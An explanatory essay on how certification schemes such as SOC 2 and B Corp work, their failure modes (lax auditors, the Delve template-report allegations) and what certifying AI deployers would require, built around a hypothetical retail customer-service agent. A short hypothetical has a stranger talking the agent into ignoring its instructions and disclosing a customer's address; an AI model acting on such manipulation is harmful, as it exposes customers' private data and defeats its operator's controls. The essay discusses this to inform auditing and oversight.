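# Certifying companies that deploy AI: how SOC 2, B Corp and Fair Trade work, and what copying them for AI safety would require

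## What certification is, who takes part, and how it can fail

Certification is a statement by an independent body that a product, process, person or organisation meets published requirements. Underwriters Laboratories certifies electrical goods for fire safety, factories hold certificates to ISO 9001 (the international standard for quality management), and a Fair Trade label on a packet of coffee means that somebody has checked the terms on which farmers sold it. B Corp certifies the social and environmental record of whole companies. In a SOC 2 report, which software firms show to their business customers, an accountant gives an opinion on how a company looks after its clients' data, which is close to certification but not quite the same.

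For some years, governments, engineers and academics have suggested extending certification to artificial intelligence (AI). Most organisations that use AI do not make it, which complicates certifying them. A *developer* is an organisation that trains or builds an AI model or system, and a *deployer* is one that uses such a model or system in its own work or services.

### A retailer and its customer-service agent

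Suppose an online retailer runs a customer-service agent, a program that reads customers' messages, looks up their orders, answers questions about returns and issues refunds of up to $200 without staff approval. The retailer rents the agent's language model from a developer and sends each message to the developer's servers. The retailer wrote the agent's instructions, connected the agent to the customer database and the refund system, set the $200 limit, and decides when a person takes over. The developer chose the training data, trained the model, tested it before release, and may replace it with a newer version next month.

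One day the agent gives a customer's home address to a stranger. Perhaps the retailer had given the agent access to every customer record, when it needed only the record of the person writing in. Perhaps the retailer's instructions were sound and the stranger got the model to ignore them, which is a weakness in the developer's product. Quite possibly both happened. An auditor who visits the retailer can examine the first cause in detail, but she can probe the second only from outside, by trying to trick the agent herself.

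Nobody has settled how to divide responsibility in such a case. In *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), the Certification Working Group found no well-developed account of who is responsible for what in the AI supply chain, or of whom an auditor should ask to verify a given claim. The group included academics, auditors and company staff, and worked under the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, the Responsible AI Institute and the World Economic Forum. It contrasted AI with cloud computing, for which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a shared set of definitions and roles in 2011. It also found that ready-made opaque models fit badly with established certification, because their builders did not have the buyer's use in mind.

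### Who takes part

If the retailer wanted a certificate for its agent, it would deal, directly or at a distance, with most of the following parties.

| Party | What it does | In the retailer's case |
|---|---|---|
| Standard owner | Writes the criteria and controls the name or mark | A body that publishes requirements for customer-service agents |
| Applicant | Asks for the certificate | The retailer |
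| Auditor | Gathers evidence and compares it with the criteria | A firm that reads the agent's logs and tests its limits |
| Certifier | Grants, suspends or withdraws the certificate | A certification company, perhaps the same firm as the auditor |
| Accreditation body | Checks that the certifier is competent and impartial | A national accreditor |
| Audience | Relies on the certificate | Shoppers, business partners, insurers |

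One organisation can hold several of these roles, and which ones it combines matters a lot. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is only the standard owner. It explains in *How to verify an accredited certification* that it neither certifies anyone nor accredits those who do, although people often call companies "ISO certified". In other schemes, one organisation holds more of the roles.

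Accreditation is the weakest part of certification, or at least the part outsiders most readily overrate. It is voluntary in most countries, according to *What is certification?* (2021) by the International Accreditation Forum (IAF). The IAF ceased operations on 1 January 2026 and now refers visitors to Global Accreditation Cooperation. *Zur Glaubwürdigkeit von Zertifizierungssystemen* (Jahn, Schramm and Spiller, 2003), a study of food labels, calls accreditation a largely formal act that does not include watching certifiers at work. For that reason, some schemes add a second layer of checks on certifiers, which the state sometimes carries out.

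A certificate could cover the agent itself, in which case the auditor tests a product. It could instead cover the retailer's procedures for managing AI risks, such as who signs off a new version and who reads the complaints. This second kind is a management-system certificate, and a company can hold one honestly while one of its products performs badly. The Certification Working Group warned that people often mistake management-system certificates for product certificates, and recommended joint certificates that would cover both the product and the procedures.

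### Licences, attestations and declarations

For occupations, *Will I need a license or certification for my job?* (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2016) distinguishes a licence, which a government agency awards and the law requires, from a certification, which a private body awards and the law does not require. The same distinction works for companies. The retailer can go on running its agent without a certificate, and its shoppers may never ask for one. The distinction blurs where a law or contract makes a certificate compulsory, which ISO notes happens in some industries. Even then, a statement of conformity gives no contractual or legal guarantee in itself, according to *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary that ISO publishes jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission.

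That vocabulary uses *attestation* for any statement that somebody has shown the requirements to be fulfilled, and *certification* for attestation by a third party. Accountants, including those who issue SOC 2 reports, use *attestation* more narrowly, for a signed professional opinion on claims that a company makes about itself. Amy Pawlicki, a vice president of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), stressed the difference between attestation and certification in a *Journal of Accountancy* interview, *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*. She said that one badge for every company would imply that they had all passed the same examination, when the engagements differ in scope and the value lies in the report itself. In a typical division of labour, the software company OneTrust selects the applicable criteria for its SOC 2 report, describes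 its own system and identifies the risks, and the auditor is responsible for expressing an opinion on the description and the controls.

Some companies vouch for themselves, which ISO/IEC calls a *declaration*, or first-party attestation. If the retailer hires a consultancy to audit the agent and controls the consultancy's work, the audit still counts as first-party. A third party must be independent of the provider and have no interest as a user, which excludes a big customer that sends in its own inspectors. Many companies call their declarations "self-certification", but Electropedia, the IEC's online dictionary, marks that term as deprecated in its entry for *first-party attestation*, and IAF's *Self-Certification Is Not a Real Thing* (2017) rejects it in its title.

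Not everyone follows this usage. Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021), in *AI Certification*, the fullest early treatment of the subject, count self-certification as a form of certification. Among the types of scheme that governments and other bodies had proposed for AI by then, they rated self-certification of AI systems the most feasible but low for accuracy, because the company making the claim also gains from it. The stricter usage seems better to me, because a buyer who distrusts a seller learns little from a certificate the seller issues about itself.

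### What buyers cannot see

Certification exists because of this kind of distrust. A shopper cannot see how carefully the retailer runs its agent, and the retailer knows this. Cihon and colleagues divide her difficulty into a selection problem (which supplier to choose) and a monitoring problem (whether the chosen supplier is keeping its word).

A buyer can see a tomato's colour before paying and learn its taste soon after. Economists writing on certification concentrate on two kinds of quality that are harder to check. *Credence attributes* show up only over many cases or at great expense, so a single buyer will rarely detect them but an organised outsider can. *Potemkin attributes*, named after the sham villages of Russian legend, stay hidden from every outsider because they concern how a product was made. In Jahn and colleagues' examples from food, a laboratory can find pesticide residue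 in grain but cannot establish from a piece of meat how the farmer treated the animal.

The retailer's agent has attributes of both kinds. Suppose it refuses refunds more often to people who write in broken English. Each customer sees only their own refusal, which might have a good reason, so only somebody who compares thousands of conversations will find the pattern. Cihon and colleagues place bias in this class, along with privacy protection across many settings and safety against rare threats. Whether the retailer tested the agent before letting it issue refunds is a Potemkin attribute, because an untested agent can, by luck, produce the same transcripts as a well-tested one. The retailer is in a similar position to its customers, because it cannot see how thoroughly the developer tested the model.

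Sellers can sometimes solve the problem of credence attributes themselves. If a firm has spent heavily on its brand, buyers can reason that it would not risk being exposed by a consumer group. Jahn and colleagues argue that this mechanism breaks down with Potemkin attributes, because nobody can expose a false claim by examining the product. Careless sellers can therefore make the claim as freely as careful ones, and careful sellers cannot recover the cost of their care. An inspector who goes inside while the work is under way can check the claim. But buyers cannot see how well the inspector did the job, so the label is itself a Potemkin good to the ordinary consumer, as Jahn and colleagues observe.

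### A worked example

Suppose two firms run agents like the retailer's. The careful firm already restricts what the agent can reach, keeps logs and tests each new version, so certification would cost it $50,000 in fees and staff time. The careless firm would have to set all of this up first, which would bring its cost to $200,000. The certificate would bring either firm $100,000 worth of business.

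When the mark is worth $100,000, the careful firm gains $50,000 by applying and the careless firm would lose $100,000, so only the careful firm applies. A buyer who knows nothing else about the two firms can then tell them apart by the mark. This works because the value of the mark lies between the two firms' costs of getting it. If the mark were worth $40,000, neither firm would apply. If it were worth $250,000, both would, and the careless firm would have to improve its practices to pass a strict audit. At $100,000 the scheme sorts the firms without changing either of them, so if certified firms later have fewer accidents, the difference is a selection effect and not a result of certification.

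If a lax auditor then enters the market and charges $20,000 to approve whatever the careless firm submits, the careless firm gains $80,000, more than the careful firm makes with its strict auditor. Both firms get certified, so buyers can't use the mark to tell them apart.

Buyers eventually notice and grow wary. Suppose the mark's value then falls from $100,000 to $30,000. The strict audit at $50,000 now loses money even for the careful firm, while the lax one still yields $10,000, so the strict auditor loses clients first. That fall is my assumption, but the value of a real mark does change with the number of holders. Elfenbein's study of eBay's "top rated seller" badge in the UK found that it helped sellers most in categories where few others held it, and helped those with short track records more than established ones.

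One remedy is to increase what a firm loses when its certificate is exposed as false. If the careless firm stands to gain $80,000 from a lax audit and has a one-in-ten chance of exposure, exposure must cost it more than $800,000 to make the lax audit unprofitable. Cihon and colleagues similarly recommend that failing an assessment should seriously damage a firm's reputation and market power. The example suggests that where detection is rare, the loss must be many times the gain.

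Jahn and colleagues thought in 2003 that companies had every reason to shop for lax auditors. Studies of ISO 9000 had found that suppliers mostly regarded certification as a chore imposed by their customers, and a company that sees it that way wants the easiest certificate available. People in the German food trade also spoke of certifiers undercutting one another on price. More recently, Pawlicki described technology vendors who allegedly promise clean SOC 2 opinions at very low flat rates and draft boilerplate reports, which an accountant signs without having done the examination. She speaks for the accounting profession, whose reputation is at stake, and maintains that most firms do the work properly. The allegations don't show how common the practice is.

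### Two kinds of decoupling

Lax auditing produces what management scholars call *symbol-substance decoupling*, in which a company holds a certificate without meeting its criteria. Cihon and colleagues also include the reverse error, in which a company meets the criteria but is refused a certificate, though the first error is the one that hurts buyers. Their AI example is "ethics washing", in which a company proclaims principles it does not enforce.

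Certification can fail even when the auditor is honest. In the German nitrofen scandal, organic grain picked up a pesticide from a contaminated warehouse, and the certifying company failed to notice. In the retailer's case, the most likely cause is that the agent changes after the test. If the auditor tests it in January and the developer swaps in a new model in March, the certificate no longer describes the agent in use. Cihon and colleagues therefore want continuous assessment by qualified independent people who collect their own evidence instead of relying on the applicant's paperwork. In ISO/IEC's vocabulary, the repeated checks are called surveillance, and a certifier can respond to a bad result with suspension or withdrawal.

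*Means-ends decoupling* is the subtler failure, in which a company meets the criteria but the harm the scheme was meant to prevent continues. Suppose the standard requires a staff member to approve every refund above $200. The retailer could comply fully, and a fraudster could still get five separate refunds of $190 from the agent.

Cihon and colleagues trace this failure to criteria that oversimplify the problem. A rule may be too uniform. For example, a requirement to use one particular dataset, chosen for its demographic diversity, becomes a handicap once a better dataset appears. A rule may also shift the harm elsewhere, as when a performance standard leads companies to use more computing power and so more energy. And a rigid list of actions can stop a company from doing something better that isn't on the list. They recommend relying less on fixed rules and more on changing the company's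 internal culture, so that its staff act sensibly in cases the rules don't cover.

Culture is hard to audit, and companies can fake what an auditor cannot check, so fixing the second kind of decoupling this way may well cause the first. Cihon and colleagues met this difficulty with a Danish label for data ethics and IT security. They thought its broad scope might encourage companies to think about the whole problem but make compliance harder to achieve and explain. The retailer's standard owner would face the same choice. It could require the agent to treat customers fairly, but two competent auditors might read the same logs and disagree. Or it could keep the $200 rule, which any auditor can check in an afternoon, but the man with five claims for $190 never breaks that rule.

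## How SOC 2 reports are produced, paid for and checked

SOC 2 combines a broad standard with checkable rules by having different parties write them. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) publishes broad criteria, for example that a company must restrict access to its data. Each company writes its own specific rules for meeting the criteria, and an accountant tests whether the company follows them. SOC stands for System and Organization Controls, where a *control* is any procedure or technical setting that a company uses to limit a risk. Only a licensed, independent CPA firm can issue the report (Mondaq, *SOC 2 isn't a software feature*).

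### From SAS 70 to SOC 2

The arrangement comes from financial auditing. When a manufacturer hires an outside company to process its payroll, the manufacturer's auditor still needs some assurance about the payroll figures. If the processor has 300 customers, 300 auditors might want to visit. In 1992 the AICPA issued Statement on Auditing Standards No. 70 (SAS 70), which let one accountant examine the processor and all 300 auditors use the result.

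Hosting firms and software companies then began to show customers SAS 70 reports as proof of good security, and some advertised themselves as "SAS 70 certified". But the standard concerned controls that affect customers' financial statements, the examined company set its own control objectives, and the examination did not lead to certification. In 2011 the AICPA replaced SAS 70 reports with a family of SOC reports. SOC 1 keeps the old purpose. KPMG's *Beyond compliance* describes how financial auditors often use SOC 1 reports in place of their own testing when a client moves its accounting software to an outside host. SOC 2 covers security and related matters, with the same criteria for every company.

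### One engagement, step by step

Suppose the retailer buys its customer-service agent from a software vendor instead of building it. The vendor rents a language model from a developer and space on a cloud company's servers. Before the retailer connects the agent to its customer records, it asks the vendor for a SOC 2 report.

The vendor first sets the scope by deciding which of its systems the accountant will examine and which of five categories will apply: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Only security is compulsory. The five categories contain 61 Trust Services Criteria, and the 33 known as the "common criteria" make up the security category. The common criteria cover matters such as the board's oversight of management, who may log in, how the company detects intrusions and how it approves changes to its software.

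The vendor also decides whether the examination covers its suppliers' controls. Under the *inclusive method*, the accountant examines those controls too, so the supplier has to cooperate. Under the *carve-out method*, which is far more common, the report names the developer and the cloud company but leaves out their controls. A retailer that wants to know about the developer's controls must ask for the developer's own report.

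Next the vendor lists its controls. For the criterion on access, it might write that every quarter a manager reviews the list of people who can see customer data. Another company might write that access expires after 30 days unless somebody renews it. The AICPA publishes "points of focus" under each criterion, but these are suggestions, and a company can meet the criterion in other ways.

Management then describes the system in writing and signs an *assertion* that the description is fair and the controls are suitable for meeting the criteria. The accountant attests to this assertion.

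The accountant tests each control. Suppose the vendor's control is to close departing employees' accounts within a day, and 40 people left in the past six months. She might inspect the records for 15 of them. She can also watch staff at work, repeat a procedure herself or ask questions. Asking is the weakest of these methods, and a rushed examiner may rely on it too heavily and take the client's word, according to *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, a February 2026 Journal of Accountancy feature that draws on interviews with accountants who do SOC work.

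How much the auditor tests depends on the type of report. In a *Type I* report, she gives an opinion on whether the controls were in place and suitably designed on one date. In a *Type II* report, she also covers whether they worked over a period, usually between three and twelve months. The retailer could learn from a Type I report that on 30 June the vendor had a rule requiring quarterly access reviews. It would need a Type II report to learn whether anyone carried them out.

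If two of the 15 accounts stayed open for a week, the accountant lists this as an exception beside the test. She may still sign a clean, or *unqualified*, opinion if other evidence satisfies her that the vendor met the criterion. If the vendor did not meet it, she signs a *qualified* opinion, which approves everything except the part she names. An *adverse* opinion is a rejection, and a *disclaimer* means she could not get enough evidence to give an opinion. Buyers usually ask whether a vendor "has SOC 2", which is a poor question because a company with an adverse opinion also has a SOC 2 report.

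### Fees, time and readers

The vendor chooses and pays the accounting firm, an arrangement called the client-pays model. The AICPA does not set fees, and prices vary with the number of staff, systems and categories covered. A small software company might pay roughly $10,000 to $50,000 for a Type II examination, and a large one several times as much, not counting staff time and software. A first Type II report can take most of a year, because the company needs a few months to write and install its controls before the observation period starts, and the accountant needs some weeks to finish after it ends. Customers generally expect a new report every year.

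Dozens of software firms now sell tools to shorten the SOC 2 process. A tool can connect to the client's systems and automatically collect evidence for which an accountant once requested dozens of screenshots. The accountants interviewed by the Journal of Accountancy welcome this, but they object to marketing that promises "compliance" in weeks or even hours. Examiners never use the word "compliance" in a SOC 2 engagement. The accountants also worry about the networks of accounting firms, often small ones, to which some software firms send their customers.

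These referrals make the accountant depend on the software firm that sends them. Giving one client a qualified opinion puts only that client's fee at risk, but an accountant who gets hundreds of clients a year from a single software firm could lose her whole practice by displeasing it. The *Journal of Accountancy*'s April 2026 ethics article, *SOC engagements*, warns accountants about contracts that make them financially dependent on a tool provider, or that limit their freedom to set the scope and timing, obtain evidence and report deficiencies. According to KPMG's *Beyond checkbox*, the most common threats to independence in such arrangements are undue influence and self-interest, and the examined company suffers when its report loses credibility. Researchers have run field experiments on how auditors' findings change when someone other than the inspected company pays the auditors.

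The finished report is restricted to readers who know enough about the system to understand it, and it is often long and detailed about the company's defences. The retailer's purchasing or security staff would read it, but not its shoppers. A company that wants something to publish can commission a SOC 3 report, a short version that leaves out the details of the tests. Many companies also have a "trust page" on their website that lists their security measures in their own words.

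### Who checks the accountants

SOC 2 has no accreditation body of the kind that stands behind ISO certificates. It relies on the general supervision of accountants, which the states and the AICPA share. State boards of accountancy license CPA firms and can take the licence away. They depend heavily on complaints, and Jeff Cook of the audit firm Fortreum told the Journal of Accountancy that firms which ignore the standards ought to end up before their board. Membership of the AICPA is voluntary, and a firm can hold a state licence without joining, as SOC2Auditors' *AICPA membership verification SOC 2 auditor* points out. (This is an unsigned directory site, though on this point it is right.)

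The AICPA checks accounting firms mainly through peer review, in which one firm inspects another's work, normally every three years. About 15,000 firms take part, according to the accounting firm Maner Costerisan. A firm that does SOC 2 work needs a System Review, in which the reviewer examines the firm's quality controls and a selection of its engagements, then gives a pass, a pass with deficiencies or a fail. State societies of accountants administer the programme for most firms. Plante Moran's *Why a high-quality SOC examination report matters* (2026) advises buyers to look up a firm's status and the date of its last review in an AICPA database.

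Peer review also follows the client-pays model, because the firm under review picks and pays its reviewer, although the administering body must approve the reviewer and accept the result. The AICPA owns the standard and is also the accountants' professional association, so it supervises its own members.

### The Delve affair

In 2026 a scandal strained this supervision. Delve, a start-up founded in 2023, sells software for getting through SOC 2 and similar frameworks quickly. It raised $32 million in July 2025. In late December 2025 an anonymous email to hundreds of its customers said that a spreadsheet with links to their confidential audit reports had been open to the public, and that Delve was writing the reports itself. Within days Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, confirmed that human error had exposed a document with links to draft audit reports, but he said that the customers'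 reports remained valid and called the email's claims false.

The full accusation came in March 2026 in *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), a post on the newsletter platform Substack. Its pseudonymous author claims to work for a former customer and to have compared notes with other customers. The post alleges that Delve supplied invented evidence, wrote the auditors' conclusions in advance and sent the results to accounting firms that signed without checking. It also claims that two firms handled more than 99% of Delve's customers over six months.

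The most widely repeated figure was 493 out of 494, which *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* (Chio, 2026) gives as the number of SOC 2 reports that were "nearly identical". DeepDelver's test was narrower. The leak held 575 files, made up of 494 draft SOC 2 reports and 81 forms for ISO 27001, an international standard on information security. DeepDelver searched the draft reports for a sentence about security software on staff devices and found it in 493. It also found an ungrammatical sentence about security policies in 492. This is good evidence of a common template, but it does not measure how much of any two reports matched. DeepDelver separately claims that customers contributed only a signature, a short company description, a network diagram and a chart of key staff.

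The test results are more damaging than the shared sentences. The leak included 259 drafts of Type II reports, for which an accountant has to test what happened at each company over several months. According to DeepDelver, the accountant's conclusion in all 259 was that one control could not be tested because the company had made no significant changes to key people or roles. If only 2% of small companies made such a change in a three-month period, the chance that none of 259 independent companies did would be 0.98 to the power of 259, or about one in 190. A more realistic rate would make the chance far smaller. The conclusion on security incidents was also missing the same word in every draft.

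DeepDelver also gives a first-hand account of being a Delve customer. Delve first quoted $15,000 for SOC 2, then dropped to $6,000 when the customer threatened to go elsewhere. The lower price included ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test (a simulated attack by hired specialists). Even if the whole fee had gone to the testers, they would have earned only $30 an hour. The post claims that the test never took place and that Delve said an automated scan would be enough. It also describes ready-made minutes for board meetings that never happened, ten default risks presented as a risk assessment, and a trust page that was complete before the customer had done any work. DeepDelver admits that the customer knowingly adopted inaccurate policies and did not tell its own customers. That admission is some reason to believe the account, because people rarely invent things that make them look bad,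 though an anonymous author risks less by confessing.

Delve published its *Response to Misleading Claims* on 20 March, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. In it, Delve said that it does not issue compliance reports and that only independent, licensed auditors sign the final reports and opinions. It described its board minutes, policies and forms as starting points that customers must edit, and argued that overlap between reports is normal because many companies adopt the same standard controls.

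Both sides agree that a spreadsheet linking to draft audit reports got out, and that Delve gives its customers draft reports and pre-written documents. They disagree on whether customers' evidence was real and whether the accountants did any independent testing. Delve's point about standard controls is a reasonable answer to the shared sentences, since two companies that adopt the same controls will describe them in the same words. It does not explain why a draft would hold the same test results for every company. The innocent explanation would be that these results were placeholders, which the accountant replaced with her own findings before signing. Settling the question would require comparing the drafts with the signed reports and asking the accountants for their working papers.

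The Hindustan Times' *Indian-origin founder breaks silence on allegations against startup Delve* reports that Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator that had backed Delve, parted ways with it in April. That month Kaushik, in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, apologised to customers and wrote that Delve had grown quickly and fallen short of its own standard. Delve was dropping some audit firms, offering free re-audits to all active customers and halting any automation that touched audit work. Kaushik still rejected the accusations, and now blamed the leak on an attacker who had bought the product under false pretences and copied the company's data. That may be true, and it would matter to a court, but Delve had already conceded in December that the drafts were genuine.

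On 21 May Chio wrote that the allegations remained unproven. He runs a firm that sells a rival way of vetting suppliers, so he had little reason to favour Delve. The allegations caused some damage even without proof. According to Chio, at least one listed company had reportedly told investors in its regulatory filings that it was "SOC 2 Type II audited", based on a Delve report. Delve's customers and others had to decide whether to have the work redone.

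The AICPA's response covered the whole market and did not mention Delve. Its *Reviewer Alert* (2026) of 13 May treats the hours that firms spend on SOC 2 engagements as a risk factor. The AICPA now warns peer reviewers that one SOC 2 file is often not enough, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026). If reviewers see warning signs, such as implausibly short timelines, they may check about five engagements from different partners for identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. Engagements that share all of these, with nothing specific to the client, count as "nonconforming". The firm may then have to revise its quality system or let an outsider review its completed work. AICPA staff also planned to contact the leaders of upcoming reviews of firms that do SOC 2 work, starting on 1 June.

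Comparing files is the right remedy, because a template report looks normal until somebody lays it beside another. The buyers who rely on the reports are badly placed to do this, since each usually sees one report at a time, under a duty of confidence. The pattern came out only because somebody had 494 reports. *The Delve Scandal*, written by lawyers and published on Mondaq, advises buyers to check which systems the report covers, how old the testing is, what has changed since and who did the audit. It adds that a claim of zero incidents across dozens of organisations should make a reader curious. The AICPA is also exploring a "SOC Quality Center" that would give participating accounting firms a badge, and buyers would then have to decide how far to trust it.

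### What the criteria leave out about AI

Even if the accountant is honest and thorough, the retailer cannot assume that she tested the agent. The AICPA issued the current Trust Services Criteria in 2017 and revised the points of focus in 2022, and no criterion is specific to AI. The criteria do not require a vendor to check how often its agent gives wrong answers, whether strangers can talk it into ignoring its instructions, or whether it treats some customers worse than others.

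SOC 2 comes closest to testing an AI agent's answers in its processing integrity category, which calls for a system's processing to be complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised. But the category is optional, and auditors judge the system against the company's own objectives. A vendor whose stated objective is that its agent replies within five seconds can meet it even if the replies are wrong.

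Two vendors can therefore satisfy the same common criteria with quite different controls, and the accountant tests only what each has listed.

| What the criterion covers | Vendor A's control, and the test | Vendor B's control, and the test |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | The agent can open only the record of the customer it is serving. The accountant tries to make it open another. | Staff log in with a password and a code. The accountant checks the settings. |
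| Finding weaknesses | Engineers attack the agent with hostile messages before each release. The accountant reads the results for several releases. | A contractor scans the web servers every quarter. The accountant reads the scans. |
| Changes to the system | The vendor retests the agent whenever the developer updates the model. The accountant picks some updates and checks. | A manager approves changes to the vendor's own code. The accountant picks some changes and checks. |

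Both vendors can receive a clean opinion and tell the retailer that they have a SOC 2 Type II report, but only vendor A's report contains evidence about the accident in which the agent gave a customer's address to a stranger.

Defenders of SOC 2 can fairly object that vendor B should not have got that far, because the common criteria include risk assessment and the accountant has to judge whether the controls suit the risks. Sean Linton, who chairs the AICPA's working group on SOC 2, told the Journal of Accountancy that readers should ask whether the controls match the risks of the industry. A demanding accountant could tell vendor B that a company selling agents cannot ignore hostile messages. But she would need to know about such attacks, and she would have no agreed list to cite if the vendor disagreed, so another accountant could reasonably accept the omission. A vendor can also ask to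 have extra criteria examined in the same report. AIUC-1, a newer standard for AI agents, is an attempt to supply the missing baseline.

Vendor A also risks having an exception in its report. If its engineers skip the retest after two model updates, the accountant has to record one. Vendor B never promised to retest anything, so its report has no exceptions and looks better to a buyer in a hurry.

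## How B Corp certifies whole companies

B Corp certification covers the whole company, including its pay, governance, emissions, suppliers and lobbying. In a SOC 2 examination, the accountant looks only at certain systems, so a software vendor can earn a clean report while treating its staff badly. B Lab, a non-profit that three friends from Stanford University founded in 2006, owns the B Corp standard. One of the founders, Andrew Kassoy, told Fortune (2020) that people at the time could not tell a good company from good marketing. Ben & Jerry's and Patagonia joined in the early years, and there are now over 11,000 B Corps, according to B Lab's *2027 Certification Fee Updates*.

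### The certificate and the legal form

The Los Angeles Times investigation *Nespresso, Dr. Bronner's and the battle over B Corp certification* (2023) describes "B Corp" as short for "benefit corporation", but the two are different. A benefit corporation is a legal form, available in most US states, that requires directors to weigh the interests of workers, the community and the environment alongside profit. A company can take that form without any review by B Lab. A B Corp is a company that has passed an assessment against B Lab's standards, and it may be based in a country with no such legal form.

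People confuse B Corps with benefit corporations partly because B Lab promoted both. Its policy director testified about benefit corporations to Nevada's legislature in 2013, and B Lab requires every company it certifies to change its governing documents in a similar way. *3 steps to becoming a certified B Corp*, a guide from Canada's state-owned development bank, BDC, describes this as amending the articles of incorporation. Companies with fewer than 50 employees must amend them when they certify, and larger ones have a year.

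The amendment protects directors who turn down a profitable but harmful deal. It does less for workers or neighbours whom the company harms, because under the usual American statute only the company and its shareholders can sue to enforce the directors' duty to consider them.

### The 80-point score

Until the end of 2025, a company applied by filling in a long online questionnaire, the B Impact Assessment. The company earned points for things like the share of employees with health insurance or using recyclable packaging, and it needed 80 out of 200 to pass. The median ordinary business scored 50.9, according to Fortune. B Lab's analysts then reviewed the answers, asked for documents, ran background checks and sometimes visited. Companies repeated the process every three years.

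Under B Corp's old points system, a company could in effect offset poor performance in one area by excelling in another. For example, a retailer with 75 points for its packaging, charity work and governance would have needed only five more for its treatment of workers to reach the passing score of 80. A rival with a decent record in every area and a total of 78 would have failed. In *Bigger. Bolder. B Corp-ier*, B Lab's Australian arm gives this offsetting as a reason for dropping the points system.

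The questionnaire also counted only good practices, so a company lost no points for court judgments or regulatory violations, the Los Angeles Times reported. B Lab reviewed those separately and could halt an application or require the company to publish a disclosure statement. Amy's Kitchen, which makes frozen meals, became a B Corp in 2020 although regulators had been fining it over worker safety since 2014. The fines totaled more than $100,000 by 2023. A union complained that the company had not disclosed this history. Amy's Kitchen denied the allegations and blamed a disinformation campaign, and B Lab posted the company's 11-page reply.

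### What replaced it

B Lab published new standards in April 2025, after a consultation that drew over 26,000 pieces of feedback from 67 countries, according to Pioneers Post's *B Corp launches new standards as 'complete reimagining' of certification* (2025). A company must now meet requirements in each of seven areas: purpose and governance, climate, human rights, fair work, the environment, diversity and inclusion, and government affairs. Strong results in one area no longer make up for failing another. Larger companies face more requirements. Every company needs a climate action plan, but larger ones must also have validated emissions targets, and the largest must publish their taxes country by country.

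B Lab doesn't let companies apply if they earn 1% or more of their revenue from fossil fuel production, gambling, pornography, prisons, tobacco or weapons. All others except the smallest go through a risk assessment, and the riskier ones have to meet extra requirements on matters such as human rights.

B Lab also dropped a plan to recognise companies that exceed the requirements, so a company that barely passes now looks the same as an outstanding one. The old score was crude, but it let shoppers distinguish between certified companies. Dr. Bronner's, a soap maker, scored 206.7 points, while Nespresso scored 84.3.

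Many of the new requirements concern procedures. For example, a company must have a method for setting fair wages and must look for human rights harms among its suppliers. The audits therefore follow ISO 17021-1, the international standard for bodies that certify management systems. The online retailer with the customer-service agent could become a B Corp without anybody testing the agent, because none of the seven areas covers how well a company's software works. If the agent gave out a customer's address, the incident would matter mainly as a possible breach of privacy law, which B Corps must obey. The human rights requirements might also lead the retailer to ask who labelled the data used to train the model it rents, and what they were paid.

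### Who audits, and how

B Lab used to both write the standard and certify companies against it. As applications surged, it outsourced some of the checking, and by late 2023 it had 66 certification staff and 20 contractors from Genashtim, an online training company that is itself a B Corp. For audits under the new standards, which began in February 2026, B Lab writes the standard, approves the auditors and licenses the logo. It no longer inspects companies, decides who passes or issues certificates. The Grocer attributes this split to European Union rules requiring third parties to verify companies' sustainability claims, though B Lab has applied the split worldwide.

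B Lab's *Audit Process* lists two approved auditors, both of which need accreditation for certifying management systems. SCS Global Services, an American firm, audits medium-sized and larger companies. Genashtim, itself a certified B Corp, owns TO-CERT, which audits smaller companies and decides whether they become B Corps.

An applicant first assesses itself on B Lab's website and uploads evidence for every requirement that applies to it. The auditor then holds an opening meeting, reads the documents, interviews people and may ask to see payslips. The auditor also visits some companies and walks through their premises, but does not go to every site. The auditor reports within 30 days of the closing meeting.

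B Lab's *The Full Certification Process* gives examples of minor and major nonconformities. If a few employees earn less than a living wage because of an oversight about when they joined, the nonconformity is minor, and the company can still get its certificate if it explains the cause and submits a plan. If the company has no method for setting fair wages at all, the nonconformity is major, and the company has six months to fix it. B Lab expects the whole process to take two to six months.

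The certificate lasts five years. Larger companies will probably have an audit every year, but micro and small companies have one only at the start, in the third year and in the fifth. Since a company has until its next audit to fix a minor lapse, a small one could underpay some staff for up to three years and keep the logo.

### Fees and other income

The applicant pays its auditor directly. But each auditor handles different sizes of company, so the applicant seems unable to choose a more lenient one, as a SOC 2 client can. The auditors depend more on B Lab's approval than on any single client's goodwill. Whether that keeps them strict depends on how B Lab supervises them, and B Lab says its procedure for this is still in development.

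B Lab charges two fees of its own. Its fee update lists the following 2027 scale for the United States and Canada.

| Annual revenue | Yearly fee to B Lab | Scoping fee for a new applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $2 million | $1,470 | $250 |
| $10–15 million | $4,410 | $500 |
| $30–50 million | $16,800 | $500 |
| $100–175 million | $31,500 | $5,000 |
| $750 million–1 billion | $52,500 | $10,000 |
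| Above $1 billion | On request | $15,000–30,000 |

B Lab estimates that audits cost a very small company $3,328 to $4,326 over five years, which brings its total certification cost to between $11,000 and $12,000. A retailer with $40 million in annual sales would pay B Lab $84,500 over the same period, plus its auditor's fees.

Certification fees made up 42% of B Lab's revenue in 2021. Donations were the next largest source, from donors including the Ford Foundation, Deloitte, JP Morgan Chase, Reid Hoffman (a co-founder of LinkedIn) and Emmanuel Faber. As chief executive of the food company Danone, Faber had worked with B Lab on a special route for certifying multinationals, and Danone later certified more than 150 subsidiaries. B Lab told the Los Angeles Times that multinationals supplied only 3% of its funding. Now that the auditors decide which companies to certify, B Lab doesn't earn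 a fee by approving a particular company. But it still sets the standard, and it would lose income if it made the standard so strict that many members left.

### Complaints and removals

Anyone can complain about a certified B Corp. B Lab UK's *Complaints about UK B Corps* says that B Lab will investigate material, credible and specific claims that a company deliberately misrepresented itself during certification or broke the community's core values. A committee at B Lab's global body handles the complaints. B Lab's *What if I have a complaint about a Certified B Corp?* sets a target of 90 days for the first review and another 90 if the case goes to the Standards Advisory Council, a panel of outside experts appointed by B Lab's board.

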